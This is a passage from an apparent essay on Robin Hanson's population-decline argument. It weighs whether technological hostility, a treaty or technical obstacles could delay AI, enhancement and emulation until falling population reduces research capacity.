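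Lasting hostility to new technology would block all three even without a disaster. Hanson expects the groups that inherit a shrinking world to discard many of today's values, and some of them might not want better machines or altered children. The hostility would have to be almost universal, because one country that kept doing research could eventually sell its inventions to the others or threaten them. Religious groups also tend to split as they grow, and some members leave.

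A sequence of causes is more believable than any one of them lasting 200 years. A treaty or a technical obstacle might hold AI back until the 2080s, when the population starts to fall. With fewer researchers, the remaining problems would take longer to solve, and a poorer, older world might spend less on trying. The treaty wouldn't need to last two centuries if few people still had the means to break it, and the decline could start later if something else had already delayed AI. But the sequence fails if AI becomes good enough to replace the missing researchers within the next 60 years, or if enhancement or emulation succeeds before the decline has gone far.
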